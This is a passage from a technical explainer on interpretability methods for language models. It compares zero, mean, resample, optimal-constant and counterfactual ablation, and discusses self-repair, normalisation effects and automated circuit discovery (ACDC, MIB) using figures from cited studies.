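| Llama-3.1-8B, 200 tokens, one position at a time | 204,801 | 204,802 |

These totals assume that the researcher only scores a fixed text. If the model writes a new answer after every change, each run needs one pass for every token it writes. Testing combinations of components also takes many runs. Shah and colleagues used between 50,000 and 200,000 ablated runs for each image, and one more run for a partner would make no practical difference.

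What zeroing really saves is human work. To patch, someone has to write a partner, check that it has the same number of tokens and that the model answers it differently, and make sure that nothing else of importance has changed. Some data comes with partners already. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Developers train reward models on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, so every example supplies the two runs that patching requires. Models that generate text don't get this structure "for free", as Nadaf puts it. (Even in reward data, the two replies may differ in length and much else, so they are a pair without being a close match.)

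### Zero is not a neutral value

The main objection to zero ablation is that zero has no special meaning as an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The rest of the model has adapted to the values a component normally produces, which may be far from zero.

An attention head might signal whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural by outputting 10 for singular and 11 for plural. Later layers have learned to use 10.5 as the dividing line by computing 2(a − 10.5), where a is the head's output. A positive result favours a plural verb, and a negative result favours a singular one.

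| Replacement value | Result in later layers | Change on a plural prompt | Change on a singular prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plural prompt (11) | +1 | 0 | – |
| None, singular prompt (10) | −1 | – | 0 |
| Counterfactual (10 or 11) | −1 or +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean (10.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −21 | 22 | 20 |

On a plural prompt, the counterfactual value replaces the plural signal with an ordinary singular one, and the mean leaves the later layers with no signal either way. Zero gives them a singular signal 21 times as strong as any real sentence would, so it doesn't delete the information about number, as a researcher might have intended.

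On a singular prompt, zeroing the head strengthens the right answer, so the intervention appears very harmful on half the data and helpful on the other half. The average damage across both halves is (22 − 20) ÷ 2 = 1, the same as for mean ablation. Averaging corrects the estimate only because the later layers in this example respond linearly, which a real model's layers are unlikely to do so far outside their usual range.

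Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale:

dose = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two matched prompts, and Δ is its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the clean prompt. A dose of +1 leaves the clean value in place, 0 is neutral between the two answers, and −1 replaces the clean value with the counterfactual one. For the plural prompt, m is 10.5 and Δ is −1, so zero ablation is a dose of −21. If the head output +0.5 for plural and −0.5 for singular, zero ablation would be neutral.

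So how bad zeroing is depends on a component's normal values. Ahmad and colleagues studied this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons (single units of an MLP) accounted for a little over half of the difference between true and false verdicts. They report that the normal values of such specialised neurons are rarely zero. The size of the change made by zeroing also varies between pairs of prompts, so a researcher who zeroes these neurons does not control how strong the intervention is.

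The result is still true of the model without the head. Later layers do rely on a value of about 10.5, and deleting it would break the model. But the size of that effect is very weak evidence of how the model selects singular or plural.

### Effects on normalisation and attention

Zeroing a component also affects parts of the computation unrelated to the information it carried, for example through layer normalisation. Before the model turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Components often write in similar directions, so removing one tends to shrink the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything left in the stream.

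Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the consequence for a head whose output no other component reads:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct contribution

The direct contribution is what the head's own vector adds to the logit of the right token, and r is the ratio of the old divisor to the new one. Say the original logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Without normalisation, zeroing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. With r = 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.31, because the other components' contributions grow by 2%. With r = 1.06, it rises by 0.07, so the head appears to have lowered the logit even though its direct contribution was positive.

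Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They ran it on a million tokens of its training data and selected the 2% on which one last-layer head contributed most to the right answer. r exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 100% when they used zeros. With another last-layer head, zeroing sometimes raised the logit of the right token although the head had been supporting it. They chose both heads as clear examples of the effect, and they note that zeroing isn't always so extreme. They advise researchers either to avoid zeros or to freeze the normalisation by reusing the divisors from the normal run.

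Zeroing one head can also change how much later heads draw from each earlier token, because each head computes its attention weights from the residual stream. To prevent this, Aoyama and Wilcox zeroed one head's attention weights and kept the original weights of all the others. In this pattern-preserving form of ablation, later heads draw on each token in the same proportions as before, so removing the head affects the answer only through the loss of the content it passed on.

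This is only a partial remedy, because the MLPs still receive an unfamiliar input, the divisors still change unless the researcher freezes them too, and later heads may copy altered content from the positions they usually attend to. Fixing the patterns also removes some real effects. The S-Inhibition heads, for example, act through the Name Movers' attention, so they would look much less important than they are if all other patterns were fixed.

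### Self-repair

Zeroing can understate a component's importance as well as exaggerate it. When Gong and colleagues zeroed the three Name Movers of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss, as their direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their normal outputs after removing the Name Movers, the logit difference dropped by a further 0.57. Removing the Name Movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

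Researchers call this self-repair. Whether it is a problem depends on the question. Zero ablation correctly shows that the model still prefers "Mary" without its Name Movers, but the small drop is a misleading measure of what the Name Movers do in the intact model.

McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and lowered it less once the replacement had reduced it. Wang and colleagues had suggested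 that dropout during training might explain backup heads, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout.

Heimersheim and Nanda find the 70% figure somewhat reassuring, because if a component adds X to the logit and repair recovers 0.7X, removing the component still causes a visible drop of 0.3X. That works for deciding whether an important component belongs in a circuit, but less well for ranking components, because the amount of repair varies. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text and found that repair differed greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. A borderline component can therefore fall on the wrong side of the researcher's threshold.

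### What causes self-repair

Normalisation is one cause of this self-repair, because it enlarges the remaining contributions and so offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide. Another cause is what they call anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one, reading the first, subtracts 0.7. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. They traced much of this effect to small numbers of neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's lost contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined.

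Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They moved the main true-or-false neurons to a series of doses and measured how much each later component then contributed to the right verdict. If a component only switched on after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Most of the contributions instead followed a straight line:

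contribution = own + γ × dose

where "own" is what the component adds at the neutral dose and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning that the component contributed more as the main signal weakened. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

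A component can have a negative slope without working against the answer in the intact model, so this account also fits backup heads that already help a little before anyone removes the Name Movers. But the evidence is narrower than the claim, because the main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose outputs visibly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They accept that some components elsewhere may be dormant until the model is damaged.

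The results in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) are more mixed. The paper reports 0.97 logits of repair after ten heads in GPT-2 XL were zeroed, and attributes it to weaker suppression, a change in normalisation, and larger contributions from the remaining components. Those larger contributions supplied 0.51 logits. When twenty or more heads were zeroed, they supplied at least twice as much repair as weaker suppression did.

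Estimates of the role of normalisation also disagree. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the repair they checked to normalisation, while Rushing and Nanda's estimate is 30%. But Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron towards its value on a matched prompt, which need not shrink the residual stream, while Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text, which usually does. Gong and colleagues zeroed the Name Movers in the IOI circuit and found that the backups became much more important. About 80% of that increase remained after they froze the normalisation.

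Self-repair does not depend on zeros. McGrath and colleagues got their 70% with activations from other prompts, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* finds repair even when experimenters leave the heads active and only round their weights to 4-bit precision. But zeros do seem to make backups harder to find. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their importance grew after they removed the Name Movers, then scored how well the ranking placed the eight known backups at the top, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.941 with zeros, and between 0.961 and 0.974 with averages, random activations from other IOI sentences, or random noise of a typical size. When they ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone, the scores were 0.603 with zeros and 0.691 to 0.753 with the alternatives. The comparison doesn't include matched counterfactual prompts, and it measures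 how easily a researcher can identify the backups, not how much of the damage the backups repair.

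## Replacement values that need no matched prompt

The main objection to zero ablation is to the value zero, not to the lack of a second prompt, so a researcher can keep using unpaired prompts and choose a better replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the fullest case for this middle position. They train a constant for each component that can replace its activation while harming the model's performance as little as possible.

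### Mean, resample and optimal ablation

The three usual alternatives to zero all need a set of prompts for the task, such as several thousand IOI sentences, but the prompts don't have to form pairs. If D is the set and x the prompt under study, the replacement values for component A are

- mean ablation: a = the average of A(x′) over all prompts x′ in D
- resample ablation: a = A(x′) for one prompt x′ drawn at random from D, regardless of x
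- optimal ablation: a = the constant with the smallest average loss over D

Li and Janson measure the loss by how far the replacement moves the model's predictions:

loss(a) = average over x in D of Σ P(t | x) × ln[P(t | x) ÷ P(t | x, a)]

The sum runs over all tokens t. P(t | x) is the probability that the intact model gives to t as the next token, and P(t | x, a) is the probability after the replacement. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero if the replacement changes no probability.

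(*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" in its other sense, for patching from a prompt's matched partner.)

The earlier example shows how these values differ. Its head outputs *a* = 10 for a singular subject and *a* = 11 for a plural one. Suppose nine in ten prompts have a singular subject, and later layers compute the logit of the plural verb minus the logit of the singular verb as 20(*a* − 10.5). The intact model then gives the right verb a far higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt.

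| Replacement | Value | Plural minus singular logit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −210 | 21 |
| Partner with the opposite number | 11 or 10 | +10 or −10, always wrong | 10 |
| Random prompt | 10 or 11 | −10 or +10 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 10.1 | −8 | 0.80 |
| Optimal | 10.39 | −2.2 | 0.33 |

With the optimal constant, the model gives the plural verb a probability of 10%. This is the best possible prediction without information about the subject's number, because the plural verb is correct in 10% of the prompts. With the mean, the model still gives the singular verb a probability close to 100% on every prompt, so it does badly on the plural ones.

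### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have done on the task without a given component. They argue that replacing an activation can hurt performance in two ways. It deletes the activation's information about the prompt, and it may also "spoof" later layers by inserting false information. Spoofing can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one. It can also give later layers information that conflicts with what other components supply, a combination that may never have occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model needed the component's information.

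In the table, deletion accounts for a loss of 0.33, because no constant gives a lower loss, and anything above that comes from spoofing. A natural activation can spoof too. The one from the partner with the opposite grammatical number makes the model confident of the wrong verb, rather than uncertain about which verb to use.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a smaller average loss than the optimal constant. Let g(a) be the average loss over D when the constant a replaces the activation. If the replacement is random but independent of the prompt, its expected loss is the average of g over the possible draws. The optimal constant minimizes g, so this average can't be lower than g at the optimal constant. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which every draw gives the same value. The proof does not cover a matched partner, because the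 partner changes with the prompt.

Researchers have no formula for the best constant, so they search for it by gradient descent. They start from the mean, run the model on a batch of prompts with the constant in place, calculate how the loss would change if each number in the constant changed slightly, and adjust the numbers to reduce it, keeping the model's weights fixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses batches of 20 prompts and up to 1,000 steps per component, stopping early if the loss on separate prompts hasn't improved for 150 steps. Counterfactual values did better than optimal ones on this benchmark. Gradient descent may miss the best constant, so the measured "optimal" loss is an upper limit on the loss the best constant would give.

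The mean activation is a sensible starting point because it would be the optimal constant if later layers responded linearly and the loss were squared error.

Training the model with dropout, so that zero came to signal a missing component, would also avoid spoofing. But Li and Janson point out that retraining produces a different model from the one under study. Dropout also encourages components to duplicate each other's functions, which makes it harder to find which ones produce a behaviour.

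### Results on the IOI task

Li and Janson tested the replacement values on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using IOI sentences. For counterfactual patching, they paired each sentence with a copy that had random, distinct names in place of the originals. The table also includes a variant of mean ablation that averages over these copies.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Average loss |
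|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Mean over partners | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

Most of the gain in agreement comes from replacing zero with an ordinary average, which requires no training. Using the optimal constant instead closes about half of the remaining gap.

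These correlations use counterfactual patching as the reference, so they measure disagreement with it, not error. Li and Janson chose it because they consider it possibly the best earlier measure of deletion, but they also argue that their own method may be better. If so, some of the disagreement between the two methods comes from flaws in counterfactual patching. A different kind of matched prompt could also have produced a different ranking.

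The proof guarantees that the optimal loss won't exceed the loss from zeros, so the only finding is the size of the gap. For the median component, the optimal replacement avoided 89% of the zero-ablation loss without giving the model any information about the prompt. This is strong evidence that the loss from zeroing comes mostly from spoofing on this task.

The comparison with counterfactual patching varies more across components. The counterfactual and optimal losses are close for the median component, but the average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss. Nearly all of that difference must come from the half of the components where the two methods disagree more.

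Li and Janson also have evidence that doesn't use counterfactual patching as a standard. They searched for circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour when everything outside them is replaced, and compared them with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% below that of the manual circuit. With the other replacement values, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% below it. Optimal ablation's results are therefore more believable if the manual circuit is nearly right, but that is part of what such tests are meant to check.

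A smaller loss does not always mean a better method. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced everything else in the model. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with activations from other inputs. *Through the Looking Glass* attributes the better result for zeros to the removal of components that oppose the prediction, which is unrelated to the circuit's quality. Li and Janson's loss partly guards against this problem because it measures distance from the intact model's probabilities, so a replacement that makes the model more confident of the right answer also counts as damage.

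### A trained constant in causal tracing

Optimal constants can also replace the noise that Meng and colleagues added to a subject such as "The Space Needle". Li and Janson trained a constant to replace the subject's starting vectors in GPT-2 XL, then restored clean activations as before. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. Restoring groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise.

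The higher peak is partly a result of the training, which optimized the constant so that the restored component would recover as much as possible. The lower figure for the middle layers is more informative, because the same training should have raised it too.

The method also weakens Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the subject's last token is a uniquely important site for the MLP layers. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at that token alone recovered 19.3%, over half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With the trained constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%. This suggests that earlier subject tokens matter more than the noise experiments indicated.

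### The case against matched prompts

Li and Janson make two criticisms of counterfactual patching. The first is that suitable matched prompts are hard, and sometimes impossible, to construct. They give three examples.

- "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" differ by one word, but that word shifts every later token by one place. Patching by position would put the activation for "a" where "city" should be, and the activation for "city" where "in" should be.
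- "Make a left turn, then walk forward one block" and the same instructions in reverse order contain nearly the same words, but few of them line up.
- A misspelled sentence breaks into different and usually more numerous tokens than the correctly spelled one, so a study of how models handle misspellings can't easily pair the two.

They expect the problem to grow as researchers move from artificial sentences to broader questions, such as which components help a model use correct grammar or reason about what people think.

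Misalignment also affects resample ablation. In the dates task, every prompt follows the same pattern ("The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18"), so a random prompt lines up with the original almost as well as one designed to match it. IOI sentences follow several patterns, so a random prompt may have a verb where the original has a name. The circuits Li and Janson found for the dates task had a loss of 0.056 with random prompts and 0.029 with optimal constants. For IOI, the losses were 1.779 and 0.176.

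They also object that the partner prompt can leak information about the original. It usually copies most of the original prompt, so its activations may still contain information that helps with the task. Counterfactual patching can therefore remove less information than replacing activations with a constant.

Despite this, circuits of 1,000 connections had a 32% lower loss with optimal constants than with counterfactual activations. Li and Janson conclude that counterfactual activations must be spoofing the model, since they do more harm without deleting more information. The inference is sound if the aim is to measure deletion. But someone who wants to know why the model answers "Mary" and not "John" may want this spoofing. In the Rome and Paris example, the purpose of the experiment was to insert the signal for Paris.

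Constants can also leak some information. They can carry everything that the prompts in D share, though not which prompt the model is processing. Mean, resample and optimal ablation would therefore miss layer B in that example, just as patching did. Averaging over a much wider range of text would recover some of zero ablation's ability to find such components.

### Objections to constants

The optimal constant takes a lot of compute to find because researchers must train it for each component and each task. When they replace many components at once, the best constants also depend on which components they replace. Li and Janson acknowledge that search methods that test thousands of candidate circuits one by one therefore can't use it. Their own search trains the constants and the choice of circuit together, which takes one to two hours on a single GPU. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang,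 Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a new set of constants for each circuit they examined, which took 9,900 to 10,725 updates on IOI.

Training the constants could also create a behaviour instead of revealing one, by activating mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson checked this by training constants around random circuits. After 200 batches, the random circuits had an average loss of 2.723 on IOI, compared with 0.176 for the circuit from their search. So the constants can't make just any part of the model do the task, though the check doesn't rule out smaller effects. They also concede that some components may have no neutral value. If every possible output conveys definite information about the prompt, even the best constant will spoof.

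A constant that is best on average can also be poor for unusual prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether IOI circuits reproduce the errors of GPT-2 small, which picks the wrong name on fewer than 1% of prompts. When optimal constants replaced the activations outside Wang and colleagues' circuit, the circuit matched the model on practically all the prompts the model got right but on only 10.0% of its errors. When activations from three-name partners were used instead, the circuit matched 91.2% of the right answers and 40.6% of the errors. The other three types of circuit also reproduced more errors with partner activations. One likely reason is that errors are too rare to affect the average loss much. But partner activations also disrupted more of the right answers, so some of the matching errors may be accidental.

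Ahmad and colleagues object to zeros because the strength of the intervention varies between pairs of prompts, and this objection applies to averages too. Suppose the singular–plural head outputs 10.5 on average, but on one pair of sentences it outputs 11.0 for the plural and 10.8 for the singular, which puts the midpoint for that pair at 10.9. On the scale Ahmad and colleagues use, replacing 11.0 with 10.5 is a dose of −4, four times as strong as inserting the value from the singular sentence. Although the average is neutral over the whole set, it is far from neutral for this pair. A value from a random prompt has the same problem, because the dose depends on which prompt the researcher draws.

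The choice of replacement value can determine whether an effect appears. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resample ablation but in none with mean ablation, and it disappeared with zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation.

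### Which position the average refers to

Activations differ between token positions, so the researcher must decide which positions to average together. In their single-component tests, Li and Janson took a separate mean for each position over 20,000 IOI prompts. This doesn't work when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt has a twentieth token, the mean at position 20 is that prompt's own activation, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged. They therefore used one shared mean for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Gong and colleagues took one mean over every position in 96 prompts. For resample ablation, they drew one activation from a random prompt and position.

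In free text, a separate mean for each position makes little sense even if the lengths match, because the fiftieth token of one passage has no particular relation to the fiftieth token of another. For their circuit experiments, Li and Janson trained one constant per component and used it at every position except the first, which holds the same padding token in every prompt. They regard this as a crucial advantage over patching, and it still gave lower losses than the position-specific alternatives. But a head may do different things at a name and at the end of the sentence, and a single constant has to replace its output at both.

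A simpler constant may be enough for some purposes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) set each number in an attention head's output to its most common value, which they call peak ablation. When they did this to a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3%. Accuracy was 49.7% with the mean, 48.0% with zero, and at most 27.0% with activations from random text. In an image model, the differences between peak, mean and zero were not statistically significant.

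Most of the activations examined clustered symmetrically around zero, which explains why zero did nearly as well as the other replacement values. Zero is therefore a reasonable value for pruning attention heads at random, but this finding is little evidence that it suits a specialised neuron whose usual output is far from zero.

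## How far the methods disagree when both can be run

Researchers can run zero ablation and counterfactual patching on the same model when the task is short and the prompts are matched. Li and Janson found a rank correlation of 0.590 between the two on the IOI task, so the methods disagree. Judging which is more accurate would require an independent right answer to check them against, which nobody has for an ordinary trained model.

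Researchers have judged the methods using circuits worked out by hand, small models built to contain a known circuit, and tests of whether a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour by itself. Most of these standards depend on a choice of replacement value for activations, and the method that uses the same value tends to score better.

### Searching for circuits automatically

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for the connections between components as well as the components themselves. A connection, or edge, is the contribution one component's output makes to a later component's input. ACDC works backwards from the model's output.

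1. It takes one edge leading into the current component and replaces what arrives along it, either with the value from a counterfactual prompt or with zeros.
2. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the intact model, using KL divergence.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge for good. Otherwise it keeps the edge.

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. One run on this task kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to a circuit that people had already found by hand.

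Conmy and colleagues compared the circuits ACDC found with hand-made circuits for three tasks: IOI, greater-than and docstring. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model fills in the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. They varied the threshold and summarised the match as an AUC (area under the curve), where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is roughly what guessing gives. They also tested Subnetwork Probing (SP), which trains an on-off switch for each component.

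| Task | ACDC, counterfactual | ACDC, zeros | SP, counterfactual | SP, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |

Zero ablation lowered every score in the table, and with it ACDC did little better than guessing on IOI. Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between thresholds pessimistically, so a score such as 0.163 needn't mean that SP ranked the edges backwards. A third method, which estimates each component's importance from gradients, scored almost the same with zeros as with counterfactual activations, and its scores on docstring and greater-than were identical to three decimals. That is surprising, since the replacement value enters its formula, and it is weak evidence that zeros are harmless.

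How much zero ablation lowers the score also depends on whether the researcher is trying to identify components or the connections between them. When Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC only on which components belonged to the circuit, it got 0.890 on greater-than with counterfactual values and 0.887 with zeros. On IOI, the score still fell from 0.880 with counterfactual values to 0.458 with zeros.

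Changing how ACDC measured performance could hurt its results as much as changing the replacement value. With counterfactual values, replacing KL divergence with each task's own score lowered the AUC from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.461 on greater-than. With that score, zero ablation did slightly better than counterfactual values on greater-than (0.491 against 0.461). The task's own score can improve when ACDC deletes components that work against the right answer, so ACDC can end with a circuit that performs the task better than the model does, which KL divergence would penalise.

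Zero ablation did poorly in one comparison on the docstring task. With the logit difference as the score and the same threshold for both runs, the search kept 177 edges with zeros and 98 with counterfactual values. The KL divergence from the full model was 3.35 for the zero-ablation circuit and 0.67 for the counterfactual one. The average logit difference was 0.48 for the full model, 0.32 for the counterfactual circuit and −2.9 for the zero-ablation circuit, which on average gave a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one.

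### Reference circuits made by patching

Researchers found all three hand-made circuits largely by patching. Miller and colleagues, who compared the methods of earlier studies, list path patching for IOI and greater-than, and resampled activations for docstring. Conmy and colleagues used the same kind of counterfactual prompt for IOI as the original study, with three unrelated names, and for docstring they reused the original study's set of counterfactual prompts. So a high AUC with counterfactual values partly means that automated patching agrees with manual patching. If zero ablation found a component that the model needs on both the original and the counterfactual prompt, this comparison would count it as a mistake.

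Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits are imperfect in other ways. Their version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges because they connected every head in one group to every head in the next, and its logit difference is 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The docstring circuit originally included two heads that turned out to be irrelevant to the prompts. It also left out a head that ACDC found and that the circuit's discoverers later added because it improved performance.

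This bias probably doesn't explain the whole drop on IOI. If zero ablation had only added some general-purpose edges to the list, the known edges would still have ranked above most of the others, and the AUC would have stayed well over 0.5.

### Cases where zeros did better

Conmy and colleagues also used two tiny transformers whose parts had known functions, because a compiler called tracr had translated short programs directly into the models' weights. One model reverses a list. The other computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so for the input a, x, b, x it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

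ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros, but with counterfactual values its AUC was 0.679 for the fraction model and 0.200 for the reversing model. Taken alone, this result seems to strongly favour zeros, because the correct circuits were not derived from patching experiments.

Miller and colleagues showed that the set of correct edges depends on the replacement value. Conmy and colleagues had counted edges as correct if the model needs them under zero ablation. In the fraction model, these include an edge from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses that edge only for the position of each letter in the list, and the positions are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with the one from another input therefore changes nothing the head uses, so a search with resampled values rightly deletes the edge. Zeros destroy the position information,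 so a search with zeros keeps it.

Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling and made all three search methods work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly with counterfactual values. A search using a given replacement value finds the circuit defined by that value. Like layer B in the toy model, the position edge does necessary work that is identical on both prompts. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task, which can't be determined from the program itself.

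Zero ablation also did better on induction, which Conmy and colleagues studied in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer. They used 40 passages of 300 tokens in which some pair "A B" occurs twice, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the second "B" and those of each candidate circuit. They had no reference circuit for this task, so they judged candidates only by this divergence and the number of edges. All three search methods generally reached a lower divergence with zeros than with counterfactual values.

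Conmy and colleagues say the reason is unclear, since they expected zeros to be more destructive. They suggest that zeros do more to disrupt "negative" components, which work against the right answer, and *Through the Looking Glass* suggests the same for its own results. But Conmy and colleagues didn't test the idea, and two features of their experiment make the result hard to interpret.

The runs with zeros used them both to find the circuit and to switch off everything outside it when measuring the divergence. The two sets of figures therefore come from different tests, and the one with zeros may be easier to pass. Zeros also gave lower divergences when the search was repeated on a model with shuffled weights, which has no induction mechanism to find. In one pair of runs at the same threshold, one with each replacement value, both runs found the two known induction heads and the earlier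 head that feeds them, so the methods can agree on the main components even when their divergences differ.

### A benchmark scored with counterfactual values

*MIB* compares circuit-finding methods on more tasks and larger models. Its creators ranked every edge in a model by estimated importance, kept the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and computed for each circuit

faithfulness = [M(circuit) − M(nothing)] ÷ [M(full model) − M(nothing)]

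where M is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Their summary score is the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. Random rankings score about 0.7.

For one ranking method, they changed only the replacement value used to estimate importance.

| Task and model | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal constant |
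|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.25 | not run |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | not run |

Counterfactual values outperform mean values in all 11 combinations of task and model. But the benchmark always replaces activations outside a circuit with counterfactual ones, whichever value was used to produce the ranking. The benchmark's paper calls the advantage "expected" for this reason and because counterfactual values better isolate the difference between the paired prompts.

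Only one test in the benchmark avoids the problem. The researchers trained a small model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, and scored each ranking by how well it separated the circuit's edges from the rest, which requires no replacement value. On this test, the large lead for counterfactual values disappeared and the order reversed, with an AUC of 0.78 for the mean, 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.73 for counterfactual values. However, the differences are small and come from a single model, and a more careful way of estimating importance with counterfactual values scored highest, at 0.81.

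*MIB* reports no results for zero ablation. To save computing time, it also trains the optimal constants before ranking the edges, whereas Li and Janson train them while choosing the circuit.

Matched prompts don't guarantee a good circuit either. When the researchers patched edges one by one instead of estimating their effects from gradients, the score on IOI was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. They suggest they may have used too few examples, because this procedure is slow, or that the effects of single edges poorly predict what happens when many edges change together.

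### One circuit, several scores

A published circuit usually comes with a score for how well it works by itself. Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it is replaced with its average activation. Miller and colleagues varied the test while keeping this circuit and two others fixed.

When Miller and colleagues replaced whole heads, using activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages consistently lowered the IOI score. When they replaced single connections, which is closer to how Wang and colleagues describe the circuit, this choice made no statistically significant difference, but the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues point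 out that Wang and colleagues would have trusted their circuit less if they had seen such scores, and might have drawn it differently.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4 ÷ 4.1, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found much higher scores when they divided first, with a few prompts reaching tens of thousands of per cent. An average close to 100% can therefore come from a circuit that matches the model on few individual prompts.

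The clearest drop in accuracy came from a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. The circuit got 0% of the answers right when the components outside it were given activations from a partner prompt, and did far better when they were given average activations. The partner prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so its activations promoted a specific wrong answer. Replacing every component with its average still gave about 33% accuracy, as expected from guessing among three sports. The circuit was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to include everything the model needs to answer, so the 0% doesn't refute the original claim.

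Miller and colleagues also got much better scores for the docstring circuit when they replaced connections with averages rather than resampled activations. They didn't try zeros on any of the three circuits, so their experiments on trained models show that scores depend on the replacement value but don't show how zeros would have compared.

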